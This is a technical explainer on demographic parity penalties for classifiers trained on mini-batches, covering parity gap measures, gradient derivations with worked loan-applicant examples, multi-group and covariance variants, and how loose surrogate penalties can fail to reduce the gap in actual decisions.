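# Demographic parity penalties in mini-batch training

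## What is demographic parity, and what does a training penalty for it do?

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, is a fairness standard for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "decline". A classifier satisfies it when it gives the favourable prediction at the same rate to every demographic group. The standard matters because lenders, employers, colleges and courts use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a college place or bail, and a classifier trained on past decisions can reproduce any prejudice in them.

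Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to make a measure of error (the loss) as small as possible. To move a classifier towards parity, a developer can add a second term to the loss, a penalty that grows with the difference between the groups' rates. Training then has to balance the two terms, because reducing one usually increases the other. Networks mostly train on small random samples of the data, called mini-batches, so in practice the developer measures the difference on each mini-batch and not on the whole dataset.

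### Measuring the gap

*Mitigation*, part of the user guide for the open-source Python package Fairlearn, gives an example with ten people in two groups of five. If we treat this as a lending decision, the classifier approves three of the five applicants in group A and one of the five in group B, so the approval rates are 60% and 20%. Group membership is the sensitive attribute, *s*, which is the characteristic, such as sex or race, used to compare rates.

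The parity gap is the difference between the two rates, in this case 40 percentage points. Writing $\hat{y}=1$ for a favourable prediction,

$$\text{parity gap} = \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) - \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0),$$

and parity holds when the gap is zero. The sign shows which group the classifier favours, though many papers drop it and report only the size. Fairlearn's own training tools use a slightly different quantity. They compare each group's rate with the overall rate (40% here), which puts group A 20 points above and group B 20 points below. A limit of one point on that measure allows a gap of up to two points between the groups, which is easy to miss when comparing results across software.

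Another way to compare the rates is to divide one by the other. In the lending example, group B's rate is a third of group A's. The best-known standard of this kind is the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). As *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) describes it, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The lending example's ratio of about 33% is far below that threshold.

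A penalty on the difference in approval rates can leave a model with a small gap but a poor ratio when few people receive the favourable prediction. For example, rates of 90% and 80% differ by 10 points and have a ratio of 89%, which passes the four-fifths rule. Rates of 12% and 2% also differ by 10 points, but their ratio is 17%, which fails.

In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding its decades-old guidelines on employee selection, which contain the 80% rule, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) from SHRM, the US association for human-resources professionals. The guidelines were only a way of assessing disparate impact, meaning a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a substantial disadvantage. A statute bans disparate impact in employment, and an agency cannot repeal a statute.

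Equalized odds, a rival standard, compares the groups only among people with the same true outcome. The approval rate among applicants who would repay must be the same in each group, and so must the approval rate among those who would default. A classifier that makes no errors always satisfies equalized odds, whatever its parity gap.

### Whether equal rates are the right goal

True outcomes appear nowhere in the definition of the parity gap, and the main objection to parity starts there. In Fairlearn's example all ten predictions are correct. On the lending reading, everyone the classifier approves would repay, everyone it declines would default, and the gap is still 40 points. Closing it takes at least two mistakes. The classifier can decline two good borrowers in group A, or approve two bad ones in group B, or do one of each, and every route lowers its accuracy from 100% to 80%. If two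 groups really do differ in how often they repay, parity means turning away some people who would have repaid or lending to some who won't, and the second of these can hurt the borrower as well as the bank. (Theorists have made this precise, with a lower bound on the error that parity forces on any classifier.)

The reply is that the recorded outcomes may differ from the true ones. Rychener and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to predict intellectual potential but has no data on it, and so trains on college grades, which may depend on ethnicity even if potential does not. They also give a numerical example, which can be illustrated with strong and weak applicants who are equally common in two groups. In truth, 70% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones succeed, regardless of group. The records are accurate for group 1, but for group 0 they show a 40% success rate for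 both strong and weak applicants.

The classifier that best fits these records accepts the strong applicants in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Its error rate is 35% measured against the records and 40% measured against the truth. The best classifier that satisfies parity accepts strong applicants from both groups. Its error rate is 40% against the records but 30% against the truth, because parity here offsets some of the bias in the records.

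The example works because it assumes that the true success rates do not depend on group. Real datasets do not contain the true outcomes, so nobody can check this assumption from the data, and the case for parity has to rest on outside knowledge of how the labels were produced. Rychener and colleagues expect the condition to hold in many of the cases of suspected algorithmic bias that reached the news, but they also say that fairness penalties do not always improve accuracy on the true target. Two people can therefore agree on all the numbers but disagree about whether to close the gap, because one thinks the labels are sound and the other thinks they carry past discrimination.

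### How a network trains on mini-batches

Take a network that predicts whether an applicant will repay. For each applicant it turns the input features (income, debts and so on) into a single number called the logit, *z*, which can be anything from very negative to very positive. The sigmoid function squeezes the logit into a probability,

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and this probability of the favourable outcome is the score. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. To reach a yes-or-no decision the developer applies a threshold, usually 0.5, so a positive logit means "approve".

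The usual prediction loss is cross-entropy. For an applicant whose true label *y* is 1 (repaid) or 0 (defaulted), it is

$$\ell(p,y) = -\,y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

If the applicant repaid, the loss is about 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss than hesitant ones. The loss also changes smoothly with the score, so even a small improvement in the score reduces the loss.

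Gradient descent uses that smoothness. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves each parameter a small step in the opposite direction and repeats. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so the program draws a mini-batch at random, averages the loss over that batch, takes a step, and draws another. Batch sizes vary a lot. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of training methods for fairness, used batches of 32 for a German credit dataset of 1,000 people and 4,096 for the largest census datasets.

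Small batches work for cross-entropy because the loss is an average of one term per person, so a random batch gives a noisy estimate that is correct on average. The parity gap compares two groups, so a penalty on it generally does not split into one term per person. Rychener and colleagues identify this as the reason it is hard to get a reliable gradient for the penalty from small batches.

### Adding the penalty

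The penalised objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(p_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\, F(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, *n* for the number of examples, and *F* for a fairness term that grows with the gap. A common choice of *F*, which Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, use in their experiments, is the squared difference between the two groups' average scores. It works with scores because yes-or-no decisions change in jumps and give gradient descent nothing to follow. Its effect on each update is to push scores down in the group with the higher average and up in the other.

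The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much a reduction in *F* counts relative to an increase in prediction loss. Suppose a change to the network would raise the prediction loss by 0.01 and lower *F* by 0.02. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the two effects cancel, and at any larger $\lambda$ the change lowers the total loss, so training will tend to make it. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the penalty.

A classifier can satisfy the penalty by giving everyone the same score, which makes its parity gap exactly zero but also makes it useless. Lohaus and colleagues found that networks can collapse to something close to this when $\lambda$ is too large. They discarded any model whose accuracy gain over constant guessing was less than a quarter of an unpenalised network's.

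Computing *F* requires the sensitive attribute of every training example, because scores are averaged within each group. The finished network needs only the ordinary features to return a score. This is useful to a lender who may not ask about race, or may not use the answer, when deciding on an application. Deleting the attribute from the data without adding a penalty is a much weaker measure because, as Rychener and colleagues point out, an organisation's other data on a person is typically enough to infer the attribute reliably.

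A drawback of the penalty is that it can lead a network to separate the groups internally and treat them differently, even though nobody supplies the sensitive attribute at prediction time. Lohaus and colleagues trained image networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "young". They tried 72 pairings of a label to predict with a sensitive attribute, and twelve values of $\lambda$ for each. They then froze every network and trained a linear classifier to guess the sensitive attribute from the network's last internal layer. The classifier tended to become more accurate as $\lambda$ rose in 71 of the 72 pairings, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. For networks that predicted "attractive" under a penalty on the gap between men and women, its accuracy in guessing sex reached 98%.

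Lohaus and colleagues argue that this is disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of their group, and that it is likely to be unlawful in many settings in the United States. They cite a 1991 amendment to federal employment law that forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, even as a remedy. They say European law leaves more room. This is a legal argument, not a court ruling, and the effect may be weaker on a table of loan records because sex is unusually easy to identify from a photograph of a face. Still, leaving race out of a penalised model's inputs is a poor defence of the model.

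### Other places to intervene

A developer can also change the data before training (pre-processing) or adjust the predictions afterwards (post-processing). The penalty is an in-processing method, meaning that it changes training itself.

One way to change the data is "massaging", a method from Kamiran and Calders. It uses a classifier to find people in the disadvantaged group who narrowly missed a favourable label and people in the advantaged group who narrowly got one, then swaps their labels before the final model is trained. Fairlearn has a tool that changes the features instead, subtracting from each one whatever a linear model can predict from the sensitive attribute. Non-linear traces of the attribute can remain, so Fairlearn recommends the tool mainly for linear models.

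Adjusting finished predictions usually means giving each group its own threshold. This takes little compute because one trained network can be used with any number of thresholds, whereas a penalty requires a new training run for every value of $\lambda$. But the standard version requires each applicant's group when the decision is made, and it explicitly uses the kind of group-specific cutoff that the 1991 amendment forbids for employment tests.

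Penalties of this type go back at least to 2012, when Kamishima and colleagues published their "prejudice remover". It penalises the mutual information between predictions and the sensitive attribute, which is roughly how much one can learn about a person's group from the prediction. In 2017 Zafar and colleagues instead used a constraint that limited the covariance between the sensitive attribute and a person's distance from the classifier's decision boundary. Both teams worked with simpler models than today's neural networks, and later researchers criticised constraints on that distance as ineffective. As neural networks became common, developers moved to penalising the gap in scores between groups directly. The version in Han and colleagues' benchmark follows a 2020 paper by Chuang and Mroueh.

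### The Adult dataset and a baseline

Much of the evidence on these penalties comes from one dataset, Adult, which holds records of 45,222 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and earning more counts as the favourable outcome. Han and colleagues trained a small network on Adult ten times without a fairness term, using a different random split of the data each time.

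| Sensitive attribute | Accuracy | Parity gap | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 85.35% | 16.67 points | 32.5% |
| Race | 85.21% | 12.23 points | 41.5% |

The gap and the ratio together determine each group's rate. The network predicted a high income for roughly 25% of men and 8% of women, and for about 21% of one racial group and 9% of the other. Both ratios are far below 80%.

About three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a rule that answers "no" for everyone is right about 75% of the time and has no parity gap. The network's accuracy is ten points higher than this baseline, and a penalty puts that gain at risk.

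Adult suits this test because its gap is large and stable. The gap by sex had a standard deviation of only 0.69 points across the ten runs. On the German credit data, the gap by sex was 7.36 points with a standard deviation of 4.35, so a penalty could appear to work or fail because of how the data happened to be split. Comparisons between papers are risky even on Adult. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies in a handful of well-known papers differed by up to 17 points, which they attribute to differences in how each team prepared and split the data. That difference is larger than the ten-point margin over answering "no" to everyone, so a penalised model's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of an unpenalised model trained on data prepared the same way.

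## How is the gap computed from one batch, and how does it change the update?

For each example in a mini-batch, the training program gives the network only the features. It keeps the label *y* and the sensitive attribute *s* for computing the loss.

### The steps for one batch

1. The network turns each example's features into a logit, and the sigmoid turns the logit into a score.
2. The program uses *s* to sort the scores into two groups.
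3. It averages the scores within each group and subtracts group 0's average from group 1's. The result is the batch gap.
4. It takes either the size of the batch gap or its square, multiplies that by $\lambda$ and adds it to the batch's average cross-entropy.
5. It works backwards through the network to find the gradient of this total for every parameter (the backward pass), then updates the parameters.

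In code this takes a few lines:

```
for x, y, s in batches:
    p = sigmoid(network(x))
    gap = mean(p[s == 1]) - mean(p[s == 0])
    loss = mean(cross_entropy(p, y)) + lam * abs(gap)   # or lam * gap**2
    backward(loss)
    update(network)
```

Both the absolute and squared forms of the penalty are common. Chuang and Mroueh (2021) use the absolute value in *Fair Mixup* and call the method gap regularisation. Lohaus and colleagues use the square in their main experiments. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) also uses the absolute form. Its network labels each pixel of an image as foreground or background, and the penalty compares the groups' average predicted probability of foreground.

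The code compares average scores, so it measures a soft gap. The hard gap compares the rates of "yes" decisions after thresholding, which are the rates applicants experience. It can't replace the soft gap in the code because thresholded decisions have no useful gradient.

The penalty adds little computation. It can use the same mini-batch as the prediction loss, and the two share the most computationally intensive part of the backward pass, from the scores back to the parameters. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *fairret*, note that the added computation therefore does not depend on how complex the network is.

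Step 3 fails if the batch contains nobody from one of the groups. A careless program would divide zero by zero and pass the invalid result to every parameter in the network. Skipping the penalty for that batch avoids the crash, though the batch then does nothing to reduce the gap. (Even with both groups present, a small batch can give a badly wrong estimate of the gap.)

### The gradient on one logit

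The penalty's effect is easiest to see at the logits, where the backward pass begins. Suppose a batch has $B$ examples, with $n_1$ in group 1 and $n_0$ in group 0. The batch gap is

$$g = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,s_i=1} p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,s_i=0} p_i .$$

If one person in group 1 gets a slightly higher score, the group's average rises by $1/n_1$ of the increase, and so does the gap. The same change in group 0 lowers the gap by $1/n_0$ of the increase. A score in turn depends on its logit through the sigmoid, whose slope is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two effects gives

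$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i} = +\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_1}\ \text{ in group 1}, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i} = -\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_0}\ \text{ in group 0}.$$

The rest depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose group 1 has the higher average, so that $g$ is positive. The absolute penalty $\lambda|g|$ then adds a gradient of

$$\pm\,\lambda\,\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_{s_i}}$$

to each logit, with a plus sign in group 1 and a minus sign in group 0. The squared penalty $\lambda g^2$ adds the same quantity multiplied by $2g$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a plus sign lowers the logit and a minus sign raises it. If group 0 has the higher average, the signs swap.

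The same two factors appear outside neural networks. *OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient-boosted trees, which are models that add up many small decision trees. Training fits each new tree to the derivatives for individual examples, and these derivatives also contain one over the group's size and, for classification, the slope of the sigmoid.

The cross-entropy gradient is simpler. For one example it is $(p_i - y_i)/B$, the error in the score divided by the batch size. It has no $p(1-p)$ factor because the slope of the cross-entropy loss contains the inverse of that factor, and the two cancel.

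The absolute penalty pushes equally hard whether the gap is 40 points or one point, while the squared penalty weakens as the gap closes. At the same $\lambda$, the two are equally strong when the gap is 0.5. At a gap of 0.05, the squared penalty is ten times weaker than the absolute one, so it will often leave a small gap because cross-entropy outweighs it. The absolute penalty stays strong near parity, but there the sign of the batch gap can change from one batch to the next, and successive updates may push at full strength in opposite directions. The values of $\lambda$ that researchers try fit this pattern. Han and colleagues tried 0.2 to 4 for their version of Chuang and Mroueh's penalty, and Lohaus and colleagues went up to 30.

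### A batch of eight

Suppose a batch has eight loan applicants, four in each group. Group 1's scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.65. Group 0's are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.30, so the soft gap is 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the model approves three people in group 1 and one in group 0, so the hard gap is 0.50.

The table gives the gradient on each logit at $\lambda = 1$. A positive gradient means the update lowers the score. Cross-entropy has two columns because its gradient depends on whether the applicant repaid.

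| Group | Score | Cross-entropy, repaid | Cross-entropy, defaulted | Absolute penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.0125 | +0.1125 | +0.0225 | +0.0158 |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.0375 | +0.0875 | +0.0525 | +0.0368 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.0500 | +0.0750 | +0.0600 | +0.0420 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.0750 | +0.0500 | +0.0600 | +0.0420 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.0500 | +0.0750 | −0.0600 | −0.0420 |
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.0875 | +0.0375 | −0.0525 | −0.0368 |
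| 0 | 0.2 | −0.1000 | +0.0250 | −0.0400 | −0.0280 |
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.1125 | +0.0125 | −0.0225 | −0.0158 |

If the applicant in group 1 with a score of 0.6 repaid, cross-entropy gives a gradient of −0.05, which would raise the score towards the correct answer. The absolute penalty adds 0.06, so the total is +0.01 and the score goes down. The squared penalty adds only 0.042, so the total is −0.008 and the score still goes up, though much more slowly than without a penalty.

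There is a simple rule for when the penalty wins. For someone in group 1 who repaid, the absolute penalty outweighs cross-entropy when

$$p > \frac{n_1}{\lambda B}.$$

In this batch the right-hand side is 0.5, so the update lowers the score of every good borrower in group 1 who is already above the approval threshold. For the squared penalty the right-hand side is also divided by $2g$, which makes it about 0.71. The update then lowers the score of the applicant at 0.9 but not the one at 0.7, which is just below 0.71. The penalty's gradient at 0.9 is one of the smallest in the table, but the cross-entropy gradient there is even smaller because the prediction is already nearly right.

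The reverse happens in group 0, where the absolute penalty raises the scores of defaulters below 0.5 and the squared penalty raises the scores of those below about 0.29.

The soft gap can shrink for a while before any decision changes. Suppose each logit could move independently and we subtracted the absolute penalty's gradient from it. One such step would reduce the soft gap from 0.35 to about 0.33, but the hard gap would stay at 0.50 because no score would cross the threshold. The seventh step would take group 1's score of 0.6 below 0.5, and the hard gap would drop to 0.25.

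### Which examples the penalty moves most

The penalty's gradient does not depend on the label *y*. Two members of group 0 with a score of 0.3 get the same upward push from the penalty even if one repaid and the other defaulted. Only the cross-entropy gradient differs between them. It adds to the push for the borrower who repaid and works against it for the one who defaulted, so the first one's score rises faster. A developer who distrusts the labels may be glad that the penalty does not use them, but the labels still largely determine who benefits.

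The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at a score of 0.5, where it is 0.25. At 0.99 it is about 0.01, so the penalty barely changes the score of an applicant about whom the model is confident. By contrast, if the model gives 0.99 to someone who defaulted, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logit is close to its maximum. Most of the penalty's effect is therefore on applicants near the threshold, which is useful because their decisions are the easiest to change.

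This dependence on confidence comes entirely from the sigmoid. The push on the scores themselves is the same for everyone in a group. Buyl and colleagues plotted the gradients for a network trained on ACSIncome, a dataset of incomes from a US census survey, and found that penalties of this type only direct scores "to uniformly increase or decrease within each group", with little information about which individuals should move. The penalty that Shilova and colleagues use compares the groups' whole distributions of scores, and its push on the scores varies from person to person. In the batch of eight, it would pair the applicants by rank (0.9 with 0.6, 0.7 with 0.3, and so on) and push hardest on the pairs that are furthest apart.

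Group size also affects the update, through the $1/n_1$ and $1/n_0$ factors. In Adult, the larger racial group has 9.2 times as many people as the smaller one. Han and colleagues used batches of 1,024 for this dataset, so a typical batch contains about 100 people from the smaller group and 924 from the larger. At the same score, the penalty pushes a member of the smaller group 9.2 times as hard. The total push on each group is similar, but in the smaller group it is divided among fewer people.

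Cross-entropy does not compensate for this, since it divides every example's loss by the size of the whole batch. Suppose the smaller group has the lower average score, and the developer uses the absolute penalty with $\lambda = 1$. The update then raises the score of anyone in that group who is labelled a low earner and scores below about 0.90, which is nearly all of them. In the larger group, the update lowers the score of someone labelled a high earner only if that score is above about 0.90. So while the gap remains, most of the changes that move scores away from their labels happen in the smaller group.

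Batch sampling affects how much each person contributes to the penalty's gradient. Chuang and Mroueh built their Adult batches from 500 women and 500 men, so each person's contribution is divided by the same number. Equal sampling also changes the cross-entropy term, because men outnumber women by about two to one in the full dataset.

### From logits to parameters

A network cannot change each logit independently because its parameters affect every example. The gradient for a parameter is the sum, over the batch, of each logit's gradient multiplied by the logit's derivative with respect to that parameter. Terms with opposite signs can therefore cancel.

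The penalty has little effect on the bias, a number that the last layer adds to every logit, because shifting all logits equally hardly changes the gap. The gradient of the bias is the sum of the logit gradients. In the batch of eight, the absolute penalty contributes +0.195 from group 1 and −0.175 from group 0, for a total of 0.02. To close the gap, the penalty has to use features whose values differ between the groups.

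Chuang and Mroueh solve a simplified version exactly. They take a linear classifier on fixed features, use a simplified prediction loss and penalise the squared gap. Let $w$ be the direction in feature space that separates the positive labels from the negative ones, and let $u$ be the difference between the two groups' average features. Without the penalty, the best weights point along $w$. With it, they point along

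$$w - \frac{u\cdot w}{\lVert u\rVert^2+\beta}\,u ,$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that shrinks towards zero as $\lambda$ grows. The penalty subtracts the part of $w$ that runs along the difference between the groups, and a very large $\lambda$ removes that part completely.

Suppose a lender's model has two features. The first is a proxy for group, such as the applicant's neighbourhood code, and is unrelated to repayment. The second is income, which predicts repayment. Let $w = (0, 1)$, so that without a penalty the model uses only income. If group 1 is one unit higher on both features, then $u = (1, 1)$, and a very strong penalty gives the weights $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The model now relies less on income, and it also lowers the scores of applicants with a higher neighbourhood code because the code identifies their group.

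The calculation offers a simple explanation for why Lohaus and colleagues found that sex became easier to recover from the last layer of their image networks as $\lambda$ rose. Unlike a linear classifier, a neural network can learn its own features, including a good proxy for the group.

### More than two groups

With more than two groups, there is no single difference to penalise, so one option is to add up the squared differences between every pair of groups. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) uses this penalty as a baseline for comparison with its own method. The sum covers only the groups that appear in the batch, so a missing group does not break the calculation. The paper's experiments on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, use 14 groups and therefore 91 pairs.

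The gradient is easier to understand than the sum. For $K$ groups with averages $m_1, \dots, m_K$, counting each pair once, the derivative with respect to one group's average is

$$2K\,(m_k - \bar m),$$

where $\bar m$ is the plain average of the $K$ group averages. Each group moves towards $\bar m$, with a force proportional to its distance from it. Suppose three groups have average scores of 0.65, 0.40 and 0.30. Then $\bar m$ is 0.45 and the derivatives are 1.2, −0.3 and −0.9. The update lowers the first group's scores and raises the other two, the lowest most strongly. As before, an individual's gradient is this number multiplied by $\lambda\,p(1-p)$ and divided by the number of people from that group in the batch.

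Because of the factor $K$, the same $\lambda$ has a bigger effect when there are more groups. A group at a given distance from $\bar m$ gets seven times as much push with 14 groups as with two. A small group also has as much influence over $\bar m$ as a large one.

Troxell and colleagues average the raw logits instead of the scores, which removes the $p(1-p)$ factor. The penalty then adds the same gradient to every logit in a group, even for people about whom the model is very confident. In the batch of eight, the average logits are 0.76 and −1.01, and at $\lambda = 1$ a squared penalty on their difference adds a gradient of 0.88 to every logit in group 1, while the squared penalty on scores adds at most 0.042. A value of $\lambda$ that works for scores can therefore be far too large for logits.

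Another solution is to compare each group with the whole batch. Buyl and colleagues divide a group's average score by the overall average and measure how far the result is from 1. In the three-group example, with groups of equal size, these distances are 0.44, 0.11 and 0.33. Because of the division, a model cannot shrink the penalty just by scaling down all its scores. Halving every score reduces a penalty on differences by half or more, even though the ratios between group averages stay the same, but it does not change these distances.

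The distances still have to become one number. Buyl and colleagues either take their norm, which is their combined length as a vector, or use a smooth version of the maximum,

$$\ln\sum_k e^{v_k} - \ln K ,$$

where $v_k$ is group *k*'s distance. They propose the second because fairness evaluations often report only the worst-off comparison. For distances this small, though, it is some way from a true maximum. In the example, the three groups receive 38%, 27% and 34% of the gradient's weight, when a true maximum would give the first group all of it.

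A developer may also want parity by both sex and race. Troxell and colleagues do this in their loan experiments by adding one squared gap for each attribute. Treating attributes separately can miss unfairness towards combinations of them. Buyl and colleagues illustrate this with four people, one for each combination of two attributes, whose scores are 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3. For each attribute, both groups average 0.5, so every gap is zero even though the scores differ between combinations. Making each combination its own group fixes this, but it leaves fewer people per group in each batch.

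The averages can also handle uncertain group membership. Buyl and colleagues let the sensitive attribute be any number, so a person might count as 0.8 of a member of one group, for example when another classifier has guessed their sex. The program then takes a weighted average of the scores, and each person's gradient is proportional to their degree of membership.

### Raising one group's scores only

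All the penalties so far lower some people's scores and raise others'. Slack, Friedler and Givental (2020), in *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML*, wanted to avoid the lowering. Fair-MAML is a method for training a network so that it can adapt to a new task from a handful of examples, with a fairness term in the loss. For demographic parity, the term is one minus the protected group's average score:

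$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,s_i=0} p_i .$$

In the batch of eight, this is $1 - 0.30 = 0.70$. Its gradient on group 0 equals that of the absolute penalty in the table, and its gradient on group 1 is zero.

Slack and colleagues describe this as a value judgement. Their main example is predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where the favourable prediction is "low risk". They would rather the model rate more black defendants as low risk than rate more of the other defendants as high risk.

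The one-sided term uses only the protected group's average, so it also works on batches with nobody from the other group, where the ordinary gap is undefined. In one test, the network had to adapt to a new task from five examples, all of them members of the protected group with positive labels.

Because the term doesn't depend on group 1's scores, it doesn't stop at parity. If both groups averaged 0.65, the term would still equal 0.35 and push group 0's scores up at full strength. Only cross-entropy counteracts this push, and a large $\lambda$ could raise group 0's average well above group 1's. A developer could prevent this by applying the absolute penalty only while group 0's average is lower, and by treating group 1's average as a fixed number in the backward pass.

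The one-sided term also raises group 1's scores, because the two groups share parameters. In the batch of eight, the term contributes −0.175 to the gradient of the bias, and group 1 contributes nothing to offset it. The update raises the bias, which raises everyone's logit. Part of the update therefore raises approvals overall without closing the gap.

Shilova and colleagues raise a related objection to FairXGBoost, an earlier method for boosted trees that adds a penalty to the majority group. The developer has to identify the majority group in advance, and the method doesn't enforce equality between the groups.

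The one-sided term can still bring the groups' prediction rates close together. Slack and colleagues trained a network with it on COMPAS, a set of records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The ratio between the groups' rates of "low risk" predictions reached 81%, but the network predicted re-arrest within two years with only 58% accuracy. Han and colleagues' unpenalised networks reached about 67% accuracy on their version of the data, where always guessing the more common outcome would reach about 55%. The two teams prepared the data differently, which may explain some of the nine-point difference.

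## Which measure of the gap should the penalty use?

The hard gap has no useful gradient. In the batch of eight loan applicants, raising any one logit by a tiny amount changes no decision, so the hard gap stays at exactly 0.50 and its derivative is zero. The only exception is a score exactly on the threshold, where the gap jumps by 0.25 and has no derivative. Adding λ times the hard gap to the loss would therefore leave the training updates unchanged, however large λ was.

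The usual solution is to replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth function $g$ of the logit:

$$G = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,s_i=1} g(z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,s_i=0} g(z_i).$$

If $g$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, $G$ is the hard gap. If $g$ is the sigmoid, $G$ is the soft gap, the difference in mean scores. If $g(z)=z$, $G$ is the linear relaxation, the difference in mean logits. The last two are surrogates for the hard gap, and either can reach zero while the hard gap stays large.

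### Mean difference and covariance

Some penalties use the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the score. With two groups, this is the mean difference multiplied by a constant:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(s_i-\bar s)\,p_i = \frac{n_1 n_0}{B^2}\,(m_1-m_0),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the groups' mean scores and $\bar s$ is the share of the batch in group 1. In the batch of eight the constant is 1/4. For race in Adult, where one group is 9.2 times as large as the other, it is about 0.088. At the same λ, a squared covariance penalty is then about 128 times weaker than a squared mean difference, so a value of λ that works for one is useless for the other. Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint from 2017 is a form of the linear relaxation.

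Covariance extends easily to more than two groups. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, take one covariance per group and add up the squares, which gives

$$\sum_{k} \pi_k^2\,(m_k-\bar m)^2,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the group's share of the data, $m_k$ is its mean logit and $\bar m$ is now the mean over everyone. Because the share is squared, a group with 2% of the data counts 576 times less than a group with 48% at the same distance from the mean, whereas the sum over pairs of groups weights them equally.

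Covariance measures only the linear part of the relationship between a numerical attribute, such as age, and the score. Suppose people aged 25, 45 and 65 are equally common and have mean scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. The covariance between age and score is zero, although the model disfavours the middle group. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki, 2022) discusses a stricter measure, the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi coefficient. It is the largest correlation obtainable after transforming both variables in any way, and it is zero only if they are independent. It is hard to compute, so in practice developers approximate it.

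### Equal means, unequal decisions

Here is a batch in which the usual penalty does nothing.

| Group | Scores | Mean score | Approved at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.50 | 3 of 4 |
| 0 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.50 | 1 of 4 |

The soft gap and the covariance are zero, and so is the penalty. The gradient of the squared penalty is also zero, and standard software sets the gradient of the absolute penalty to zero at this point. The hard gap, however, is 50 points. In the soft gap, group 0's one confident approval, at 0.9, offsets two applicants who narrowly missed.

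A penalty on mean logits does worse. The mean logit is −0.04 for group 1 and 0.13 for group 0, so the update would raise group 1's scores even though that group already gets three approvals out of four.

Shi and colleagues state that reducing their surrogate penalty does not guarantee a smaller gap in decisions, so they measure the decisions separately. They trained logistic regression and a similar linear classifier on 36,177 people from the Adult dataset. Raising λ from 0 to 2 cut the hard gap in decisions between men and women by 41% on held-out data and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

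The opposite mismatch also occurs. If one group scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and the other scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 approves half of each group. A threshold of 0.7 approves half of the first group and none of the second, a gap of 50 percentage points. Grari and colleagues point out that parity in yes-or-no outcomes still allows such differences in scores. They work on insurance, where predictions set prices, so these differences directly affect what customers pay.

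### How training exploits a loose surrogate

Gradient descent lowers the penalty by whichever route is easiest, and that may leave the decisions unchanged. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) showed how this happens with the linear relaxation.

One flaw of the linear relaxation is that it does not depend on the bias term. In the original batch of eight, adding 0.6 to every logit raises group 1's approvals from three to four and leaves group 0's at one. The hard gap rises from 0.50 to 0.75, while the difference in mean logits stays at 1.77.

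The other flaw gets worse as models become more flexible. Lohaus and colleagues trained a flexible classifier on 1,000 people from Adult with the linear relaxation as a constraint. Tightening the constraint reduced the hard gap when they kept the model simple, but had no effect when they allowed it to be complex. They explain that a complex model can satisfy the constraint by changing its logits sharply for a few selected people, which shifts the group's average a lot but changes almost no decisions.

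They also examined a 2019 method from Wu and colleagues that provides a guarantee by bounding the hard gap from above and below. On a small artificial dataset, no classifier could satisfy both bounds unless the tolerance was above 1.13. The guarantee was useless there because the gap can never exceed 1.

SearchFair, the remedy in the 2020 paper, keeps the loose surrogate but checks the hard gap directly. It uses a signed penalty, without the absolute value, so increasing λ moves the model from favouring one group to favouring the other. Under mild conditions the hard gap changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero at some value. SearchFair finds that value by repeatedly halving the range of λ.

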